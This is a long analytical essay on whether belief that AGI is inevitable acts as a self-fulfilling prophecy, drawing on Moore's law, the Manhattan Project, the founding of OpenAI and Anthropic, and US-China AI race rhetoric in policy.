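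Intel had a practical reason to promote Moore's law, because it couldn't keep up the pace alone. A new generation of chips requires new materials and new manufacturing equipment, most of which come from other companies. A supplier may lose customers to a rival if it is two years late, but it has no customers at all if it is two years early. If all the companies expect the same schedule, they can invest at the same time with less fear of making a product nobody can use.

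In the early 1990s, when the pace was becoming harder to sustain, American chip companies wrote this schedule down in a national technology roadmap. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Moore and his closest associates established both this roadmap and the international version that followed. The roadmaps gave dates by which the industry would need particular improvements, and highlighted those that nobody yet knew how to make. Engineers could see which problems they had to solve and by when, much as the chemists could once their figure was in the proposal. Moore came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", a remark van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

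But the belief didn't produce the trend alone. For decades engineers could keep making components smaller, which made chips faster as well as cheaper. Moore estimated in 1975 that larger chips and finer lines accounted for a little over two-thirds of the growth in components per chip since 1965, and cleverer design for the rest. The market for memory chips was also almost bottomless, according to Mollick, so a company that could fit twice as much memory on a chip would have made money even if nobody had heard of Moore's law. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* denies that any of this was inevitable and credits hard work and market incentives, but it also mentions the special properties of silicon.

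Engineers also missed some of the industry's targets. Moore expected a new kind of memory chip to sustain the faster pace of growth until about 1980, when it would slow to a doubling every two years. The chip failed because background radiation disturbed it, and growth slowed almost at once. The international roadmap projected large increases in clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second. In the mid-2000s faster chips became too hot to be practical, and the 2007 edition cut those projections sharply. The same companies, using the same roadmap, continued to fit more components on a chip but couldn't keep raising its clock speed.

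Moore's law therefore meets the conditions only in part. Belief in it changed what companies did and probably made progress faster and steadier. Nobody can rerun the history of the chip industry without that belief, but engineers would very likely have made chips denser anyway, on a less regular schedule. People in the industry also knew they were working to a target, so they were less deceived than Merton's depositors, though outsiders were more likely to mistake the target for a law of nature.

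### Whether, when and in what form

A belief that AGI is inevitable could affect whether anyone builds it, when they do, or what kind of system they build. The numbers below are invented to show how these effects differ.

Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 if few people think it inevitable, and a 75% chance if most engineers and investors do. In 100 worlds where the belief is common, AGI would then arrive by 2040 in 75. If the belief never prevents AGI, it would have arrived by then anyway in 60 of those worlds, and in the other 15 it arrives in time only because of the belief. This makes "AGI by 2040" a partly self-confirming forecast. When it comes true, there is a one in five chance that the belief made the difference. Believers would see the same outcome in all 75 worlds, so they could feel equally vindicated in each.

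Whether a belief about AGI makes itself true can depend on whether it includes a deadline. Suppose the belief changes only the date AGI arrives, from 2045 to 2035. A prediction that AGI would arrive by 2040 would then be true because of the belief, while a prediction that it would arrive eventually would have been true anyway.

Bringing AGI forward can also make it slightly more likely to arrive at all. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year, starting in 2026, that a disaster or ban permanently ends the research. The research would then have about a 91% chance of lasting until 2045 and about a 96% chance of lasting until 2035. Moving AGI from 2045 to 2035 would therefore raise the chance that anyone ever builds it by about five percentage points.

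Belief has probably had its clearest effects on which form a technology takes. Several kinds of gyroscope were available for navigating airliners, and the laser gyroscope came to dominate largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy, according to a review of MacKenzie's book in Books and Culture. The economic historian Paul David, whom MacKenzie quotes, makes a similar point about typewriter keyboards. If typists learn the layout they expect offices to buy, and offices buy the layout they expect typists to know, a layout can win merely because people thought it would.

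A technology that wins in this way may later become the best one because it receives most of the money and attention. If investors expect AGI to come from ever larger neural networks, they will pay for the chips and engineers those networks need, and other approaches will fall further behind. In 20 years, neural networks might look like the only design that could have worked, even if another had been just as promising at the start.

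### Where belief runs out

None of these effects can make an impossible machine possible. In 1920 Charles Ponzi offered investors in Boston a 50% return in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. The trade could not have worked on any scale, and he never tried it. The promise seemed true for a few months because he paid earlier investors with money from later ones. Investment quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July alone. Their belief funded the payments but could not make the coupon trade work, and the scheme collapsed.

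Belief can have more effect when the goal is possible but difficult, because believers fund more attempts. Confident investors might fund ten approaches to AGI instead of two, which improves the odds of success if AGI is within human reach. Otherwise, even a thousand approaches would all fail. Increased spending is therefore evidence that people believe in AGI, but not that it is possible.

Quality can also overcome a false belief. Biggs describes an experiment in which researchers let people download songs from a website and secretly reversed the popularity rankings partway through. The least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular lost them, but the best songs gradually climbed back up. If the most promising approach to AGI is unfashionable today, researchers may return to it later, though resuming an abandoned research programme takes far more effort than listening to a song.

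### Prophecies that defeat themselves

A prediction can also cause people to prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though the more common term now is "self-defeating prophecy". A forecast of heavy traffic may keep so many drivers at home that the roads are clear. A forecast that AGI will arrive within five years might frighten governments into restricting it, or raise investors' hopes so high that they pull out when AGI is late.

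The same forecast can make itself both more and less likely to come true. Suppose AGI would otherwise have a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. If confidence in its arrival attracts investment that raises that chance by 15 percentage points, but also provokes opposition that lowers it by 20, the chance falls to 55%. The belief is then self-defeating on balance, although someone who looked only at the investment would conclude that it was self-fulfilling.

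Even people who want a technology can hold it back by making promises that are too vague. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* studies two areas of nanotechnology, flexible electronics made from organic materials and drug delivery by tiny particles. Broad promises strongly influenced policy in both. But nobody had specified what customers would want, so companies hesitated to invest in particular products and each waited for others to move first.

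Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vagueness has helped AGI instead. On this view, nobody can easily check promises about a distant and undefined future, so investors stay interested for longer than they would in an ordinary fad. The two accounts are compatible if venture capitalists will pay for vague promises that manufacturers won't. But the argument is theoretical, based on statements by AGI's promoters, and Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't measure how much money the vagueness attracted.

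The belief that AGI is not inevitable could also fulfil itself. In a stag hunt, governments that expect their rivals to hold back have a good reason to do the same. MacKenzie gives an example of how believing a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Some people feared that more accurate nuclear missiles would make a first strike tempting, but they often felt unable to object because they assumed that no arms control agreement could stop accuracy from improving. Their failure to object helped make the improvement possible.

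Believing that AGI can be stopped isn't enough to stop it. If governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still do better by racing, whatever the others do.

### Influence is not falsehood

MIT Technology Review gave the danger of self-fulfilling prophecy as a reason to reject fatalistic rhetoric. That danger may be a good reason to be careful about what one says in public, but it isn't evidence that the fatalists are wrong. A belief can help make itself true and also be true for other reasons. In some studies of painkillers, experimenters give some patients a drug openly and give others the same drug through a drip without telling them. If the patients who know about the drug feel less pain, the extra relief comes from their belief, but the drug can still work on those who don't know. A patient who thinks "this injection will help me" may therefore be right partly because of the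 drug and partly because of her belief.

In the same way, AGI could be certain to arrive because it is so useful, and arrive sooner because people expect it. To show that the belief is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, a critic has to show that AGI would not have arrived without it. Calling the belief a self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't show this, because doing so already assumes it.

Suppose someone builds AGI in 2040, and would never have built it if people had not thought it inevitable. A critic who showed this would have refuted the strongest version of the inevitability claim, that someone would build AGI whatever people chose, even though the prediction that somebody would build it came true. A determinist could answer, as Chrysippus did about the doctor, that the belief was itself bound to arise. That would need its own evidence, which the arrival of AGI wouldn't provide.

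## Did belief in inevitability help to create the companies now building AGI?

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of scientists building a dangerous technology because they expected somebody else to build it first. Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe joined the American project for "one overarching reason", according to IEER's *Always the Target*: Germany had first-rate scientists, and the United States had to have the bomb before Hitler did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted the bomb only as a deterrent and never meant the Allies to drop one, even on Germany. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his explanation that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using a bomb.

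Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. Its army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the country's physicists carried on with a small reactor programme. Los Alamos opened the following year, but the Allies didn't find convincing evidence of the state of the German programme until November 1944, when their intelligence officers seized German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Rotblat recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he heard at about that time that the Germans had given up "a long time before".

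He already had doubts. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had also reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to be ahead if the Americans were taking so long. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

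Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945 and the first test took place on 16 July, so for the ten weeks before the test nobody at Los Alamos can have been racing Germany to build a bomb. Rotblat talked to colleagues about why they had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work. His own departure can't have influenced many of them, because security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

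The expectation of a German bomb never came true, so it wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. But it helped fulfil a vaguer prediction, that somebody would soon have a bomb. Physicists in several countries already understood the principle, and the Soviet Union would probably have built one eventually. The fear of Germany therefore most clearly affected who built the bomb first and when. It also mattered more in starting the project than in finishing it.

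### The email of May 2015

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and is the first in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

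Altman's first claim is the collective one, that humanity as a whole couldn't stop, and he gives no argument for it. He then makes the replacement argument and adds a preference about who does the replacing. He doesn't consider whether a second well-funded laboratory would make Google hurry. A month later he told Musk that the new laboratory should aim to build general AI before anyone else did, for "individual empowerment" and with safety as a "first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. Evidently he thought regulation might do some good, even if it couldn't stop AI altogether.

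The email is better evidence of what Altman believed than anything he has written for the public. But it was also a pitch to Musk, a rich man who feared DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought in 2014. Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", so an appeal to beat Google was well chosen. Both men did have some background in the subject. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, both had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI, and had met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

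OpenAI launched that December. Its founders had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. OpenAI later said the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Still, the $1 billion announcement made the new laboratory look like a serious competitor from the start.

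Its rivals apparently thought so too. On the day of the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers", and the next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000, to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk guessed that within two or three years the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10%, though perhaps not 50%, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be good advice for a single company, but if all the companies follow it, each will think the others are closer to AGI than they are, and all will hurry more than the facts justify.

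In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, sent Musk a memo called "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only needed faster computers. With enough hardware, he wrote, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". This is a version of the conditional claim, and Sutskever concluded from it that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and spend exponentially more on hardware every year. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware.

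Here a forecast became a set of requirements, as in van Lente's account of technological promises. The requirements remained even though parts of the forecast were badly wrong, including the prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. OpenAI says it changed its structure to attract the capital it needed. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. In an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he wrote that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", although he thought even Tesla would probably fail.

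OpenAI almost certainly sped up the field. It had done so in a small way by July 2017, when Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. DeepMind belonged to Google, and OpenAI had been founded so that Google wouldn't be the first to build AGI. The effect was much larger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened a rival chatbot to the public the following March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April. Nobody knows how many months or years this saved, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT depends on, in 2017, and Google would presumably have turned it into products at some point.

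### Anthropic's bet

Several senior researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The split followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and weren't confident that it would go well.

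A later statement of Anthropic's reasoning is closer to Altman's email. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet", in a passage reproduced by kouteiheika, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News. If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company believes, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. But if AI would not come regardless, or would come much later without another competitor, the company has taken a risk it could have avoided.

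Anthropic's founders knew that joining a race might make it faster. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* reported an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, so that its research would be relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the others. This is second-hand, and if it was the policy, it didn't last. By late 2026 many people regarded Anthropic as the leader, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi. Matuschak had complained that *Core views on AI safety* didn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all be under strong pressure to accelerate. His criticism was fair in 2023, and later events have strengthened it.

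People who worried about AI helped to build Anthropic. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical post, says that well-known figures in the AI safety community recommended that engineers apply and that allied billionaires invested. Many of these people would probably not have funded an ordinary AI startup, but the belief that somebody would build powerful AI anyway gave them a reason to fund this one.

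There is less evidence about the companies founded later. Musk signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion by March 2025, according to a report cited in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. The institute, a critic of the industry, thinks talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, because "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will".

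Altman and Musk started OpenAI because of Google, and people who had worked at or funded OpenAI later started three more companies. Each new company gives the others another rival to point to. But industries also split like this without a belief in inevitability. Gordon Moore left Fairchild to co-found Intel, and many of his colleagues left to start chip companies too, mainly because they saw an opportunity and disliked how Fairchild was run. The chain of breakaway AI companies could therefore have come from ambition or from belief in inevitability.

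### Does the money starve the alternatives?

A prophecy could also fulfil itself by attracting so much money and talent that nothing else gets built. O'Sullivan makes this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema. In his account, investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be there, and governments hold off regulating to avoid handicapping their own leading companies. As resources flow to AGI, he writes, "alternative approaches to AI starve", and people who might have worked on explainable AI go instead to laboratories that scale up language models.

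The mechanism is plausible, but O'Sullivan gives no figures for what the alternatives received before and after. "Starve" could also mean either that they get a smaller share of the money or that they get less money. Suppose yearly spending on AGI rises from $1 billion to $50 billion while spending on other approaches rises from $4 billion to $8 billion. The alternatives' share has fallen from 80% to 14%, yet they have twice as much money as before. They are worse off only if the things they need, such as chips and good researchers, have become more than twice as expensive. Donovan similarly complains that hype in general takes resources from the "hard stuff" and gives them to quick wins, but also offers no data. To test either claim, researchers would have to track grants, salaries and computing budgets for particular lines of research over about ten years.

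According to Greg Brockman in the OpenAI emails, early in 2016 one researcher was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in stock, and another had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI laboratory. Few universities could have matched that. Companies were thus already bidding heavily for AI researchers within months of OpenAI's founding. A belief about AGI probably doesn't explain most of this bidding, since Facebook and Google had advertising and search businesses that used the same skills.

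Similarly, a technical change caused universities to fall behind in computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that academic laboratories could once compete with Google, because a large cluster let Google run more experiments but not bigger ones. Then several groups learned how to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and the smallest competitive cluster became 10 to 100 times larger. Belief in AGI may have determined how much companies then spent on those clusters, but universities would have struggled to keep up anyway.

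If belief in AGI was ever decisive for investment, it was most likely in the early years, when the sums were small and there was little else to go on. The donors of 2015 had no popular product to judge, and Microsoft had seen very little in 2019. The much larger sums came after ChatGPT appeared, when investors could see a product with a huge number of users. As Belsunces Gonçalves recounts, Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank in April 2025.

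### What the leaders' essays can and can't show

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays that appeared within weeks of each other in 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. His title refers to "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term from the sociology of science for shared, publicly performed visions of a desirable future that technology will make possible. His method is close reading, with attention to what each text leaves out. He finds four moves in both essays:

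- The writer disowns the role of prophet and then makes prophecies.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history.
- He admits risks in a way that leaves the optimistic forecast untouched.
- He makes his kind of company seem indispensable without mentioning its commercial interests.

Some of Barkett's examples are convincing. Altman sums up decades of disputed research and expensive bets as "deep learning worked", as if it had happened without anyone's effort. Other examples are weaker. Altman's essay says the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", but if the path depends on human will, humanity doesn't have to take it. Barkett also quotes the phrase "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency" as evidence of how Amodei treats AGI. But Amodei was writing about humanity's moral intuitions, which he thinks lead towards democracy and the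 rule of law.

Barkett argues that two competitors had reason to present different visions, so the similarity between their visions must be partly due to the position both companies occupy. This argument is weaker because Amodei worked at OpenAI for more than four years before he left to found Anthropic, and the two men may have picked up the same ideas there. Barkett also has no comparison case, such as an essay by the head of an AI company that doesn't claim to be building AGI.

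Barkett accepts that the essays are partly signals to investors and regulators, but thinks they also create the role of trusted steward that the executives then fill. He acknowledges that his method can't show how audiences respond, so it can't show whether anyone grants the executives that role. It also can't explain the founding of the companies, since both essays came years afterwards.

Belsunces Gonçalves's broader study of "deep hype" examines statements and documents by AGI's leading promoters and sorts the uncertainties they exploit into nine kinds, from what AGI means to whether it would threaten humanity's existence. One kind is economic value. According to reports cited in the study, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as a system that generates at least $100 billion in profits. The study is an interesting catalogue of how promoters talk, but it is not a reliable guide to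 what caused what. It places the open letter calling for a pause six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but the letter came out about eight weeks before the testimony.

### People who feel they can't stop

Late in 2026 the writer Ruxandra Teslo described a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among the people creating AI. She said she had told a New York Times reporter that some of them wanted an external force to stop them but felt they couldn't stop on their own. This is one outsider's impression, from a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, and she doesn't say how many people she means. But it fits with the letter that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed that July, asking the US government to help create the means to slow down.

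These people seem to believe the single-actor claim, that their own company can't usefully stop, and they may well be right about that. Their helplessness isn't fatalism, because someone who wants the government to step in must think the government could do it. Their view is nearly the opposite of what Altman wrote in 2015, when he doubted that humanity could be stopped from developing AI at all.

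An OpenAI employee who posts as roon gave a different explanation in the same discussion. He wrote that being "agi pilled", or convinced that AGI is coming, had been "the single most important predictor of success" for any organisation in recent decades, and that organisations converge on bringing AGI about faster, whatever their original goals. If he is right, belief could shape the industry without changing anyone's mind. Investors and customers would reward the companies that bet on AGI, the doubters' companies would stay small, and after ten years believers would run the industry. But this pattern is easy to find in hindsight, because people forget the believers who went bankrupt.

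Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Unlike Rotblat, he could give his reasons in public, and they helped to set off a political argument about AI, but the work continued after he left, as it had after Rotblat left.

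### Would the same companies exist anyway?

Founders need to think AGI is possible, and probably fairly close, before they start a company to build it, but they don't need to think it is inevitable. Believing it is inevitable changes what they do only if they would prefer that nobody built it.

| The founder thinks | AGI will do more good than harm | AGI is too dangerous to build unless others will anyway |
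|---|---|---|
| People could stop AGI | Builds it | Campaigns to stop it |
| Nobody can stop AGI | Builds it | Tries to build it first and more safely |

Altman opened his email by asking whether anyone could stop AI, which fits the right-hand column. A month later he wrote about individual empowerment, which seems closer to the left. Anthropic's talk of a bet also suggests the right-hand column, but in November 2026 Amodei called a halt undesirable as well as infeasible. A founder who wants AGI can conveniently cite inevitability to justify a decision they would have made anyway for other reasons.

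There were plenty of other motives. After describing how prophecy steers the industry, O'Sullivan writes that profit is "really what all this is about". If so, the prophecy may be little more than advertising. Profit explains the investors of 2023 and later very well, but it explains OpenAI's first employees less well. According to Brockman's figures, Wojciech Zaremba, the researcher with the $1.25 million offer from Facebook's laboratory, joined when OpenAI was offering its founding team $175,000 a year each and a small stake in Y Combinator's startups. Something other than immediate pay attracted him. It could have been the mission, which rested on the idea that someone had to beat Google, or the chance to do interesting research with brilliant colleagues.

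Curiosity was the most common reason Rotblat heard at Los Alamos, and Sutskever's memo expresses a lot of it. The results were also impressive enough to attract people with no theory about where history was heading. According to Anthropic, some of its founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and that the computation going into the largest ones was growing tenfold every year. In 2019 they helped to turn this into a precise forecast of how much a model would improve with size. Anyone who had seen that forecast had a good reason to raise money and build a bigger model, whether or not they thought someone else would.

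The strongest point for the rival explanation is that Altman was reacting to a laboratory that already existed inside Google, a company with enormous profits and its own reasons to want better AI. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, there would very probably still have been a serious attempt to build AGI. Belief in inevitability is therefore a poor explanation for why the effort began, but a much better one for the number of companies now competing, and so for the pace. Judging by the available documents, it probably helped to create OpenAI, and it helped Anthropic win the support of people who would otherwise have been wary. Those effects matter to how soon AGI comes but have little bearing on whether it eventually does.

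Better evidence could change this assessment. Researchers could look at what founders do when their stated reason disappears, as it did for the physicists when Germany was no longer a rival. OpenAI's reason was to keep Google from being first. By early 2023 Google was behind, and OpenAI sped up. This resembles the physicists' continued work at Los Alamos in 1945, except that OpenAI had new rivals by then, including Anthropic, and could say it was now trying to keep one of them from being first. The test would be conclusive only if every other company verifiably stopped. If a founder still carried on, their motive was never that someone else would build AGI anyway.

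Private records from before each founding would also help, especially if they show that the founders seriously considered campaigning for a halt. So would records of people who turned down jobs or investments. If they were as excited about the technology as the people who accepted, but thought it could be stopped, that would suggest the belief in inevitability influenced their decisions. Researchers could also compare investment in the months after an impressive new model with investment in the months after a confident forecast without a new model. And they could ask a random half of job applicants at an AI company to read the best case that governments could halt AGI, then see whether fewer of them accepted the job.

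## Does the belief discourage governments and the public from intervening?

If officials think nobody can stop AGI, they have little reason to try, and voters who agree have little reason to ask them to. The belief would then go untested, because the people best placed to disprove it would never try to stop AGI.

But politicians seldom put it that way. They are more likely to say that their country is in a race, which often leads to the same conclusion, that their country should build AGI because someone is going to build it anyway.

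### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, such as neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict. Talk of a race can help start one, because a government that hears it is losing has a reason to speed up, and so does a rival that sees it speeding up. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American defence think tank CNAS, warned that the mere perception of a race would lead countries to rush out unsafe systems. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, found similar worries among critics of that narrative, who think it makes militarisation self-reinforcing.

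The "missile gap" shows how this can happen. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government still ordered a thousand new missiles, partly because the air force and Congress wanted even more. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States. The false alarm helped turn a largely imagined race into a real one, though Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to catch up, especially after the Cuban crisis of 1962.

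Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric about an AI race also reflected real changes, as research groups competed for a small pool of talent and China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the paper argues that the story of the United States and China racing to dominate the world through AI started out as "a fiction" and is still largely untrue. On this view, the only real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

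In an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. China's leaders hadn't made AGI a national target and were more interested in getting businesses to use AI. There was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, adds that AI+, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released that March mentions general AI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. A state project to build AGI would probably require pooling the country's computing power, which the government hasn't done.

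These two articles aren't independent, because Transformer based much of its account on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the organisations that shaped President Biden's China policy.

There is fairly good evidence of what China's government has announced, but weaker evidence of what it would do with more chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that China was running several races, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. China is working hard to make its own chips, which could lead it to join a race to AGI if shortages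 are keeping it out, but not if it isn't interested.

Many people in Washington think an AI race with China is already under way. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* describes a congressional hearing where Representative John Moolenaar took China's desperation for American-designed chips as a sign of how much it wants to dominate AI. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a policy think tank, told the same hearing that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". China's demand for chips shows that it wants powerful AI, but it would want the chips for its factories and armed forces even if nobody there cared about AGI.

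The American story could still become true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. The direct evidence for this is thin. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race "to achieve global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

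### Does the race argument change decisions?

Technology companies have used China as an argument against regulation since well before ChatGPT. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, in support of every proposal. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win the "AI War", but less than two years later he argued that the path to superintelligence was not inevitable.

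According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

Members of Congress from both parties repeat the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that such talk has led the United States to sacrifice regulation. It quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell saying "we want to win against China". But showing that the argument influenced policy would require a decision that would have gone differently without it, and the quotations don't provide one. The failure of California's SB 1047 isn't a clear example. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill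 in September 2024, he objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

A decision in May 2026 is better evidence. Trump was due to sign an order setting up a voluntary process for the government to review new AI models before their release, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Lawfare. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, 12 days after the planned signing.

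Trump's explanation may be incomplete. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, reports that Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played a key role in lobbying against the order. They may have persuaded Trump with the race argument, or he may have given them what they wanted and cited China as the reason. Either way, the race argument contributed at most to a short delay and perhaps some changes to an already voluntary measure.

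Fear of losing a race can also make governments intervene more. In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer traces this partly to officials who worried about AGI and thought the first country to get it would gain irreversible dominance. If that is right, taking AGI seriously helped produce one of the most forceful AI policies of the decade, although it targeted China, not American companies.

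But governments can use the race as a reason not to regulate even if they don't believe in AGI. Trump's adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Sacks defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. For officials like these, the race is about exports and market share, and convincing them that AGI isn't inevitable probably wouldn't change their minds about regulation.

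### What strategies and manifestos can show

Bareis and Katzenbach, in *Talking AI into Being*, compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as a revolutionary technology that was bound to transform society, then argued that the outcome was uncertain enough to require national leadership. The futures they promised differed with each country's culture, politics and economy. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help to bring these futures about by spending heavily on them, which produces a "lock-in". A government that has invested in a promise wants a return, much as the funding agency in van Lente's account held researchers to their promises.

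Governments did spend the money, but the documents can't show that they spent it because they thought AI was inevitable. A minister who wanted to support local industry for other reasons might have used the same words. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on national control over AI, similarly notes that policy texts are a better guide to governments' intentions than to their later actions. The strategies also predate ChatGPT and are mostly about the spread of AI through the economy rather than the invention of AGI.

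In these strategies, inevitability is an argument for government action, but it seems to discourage governments from refusing the technology.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed one text from each of three camps: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI already does to marginalised groups. They compared what the texts say about the future, the social order, the role of science and how much power people have to change course. They conclude that each text treats AI's path as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy, and that this narrows the options policymakers consider.

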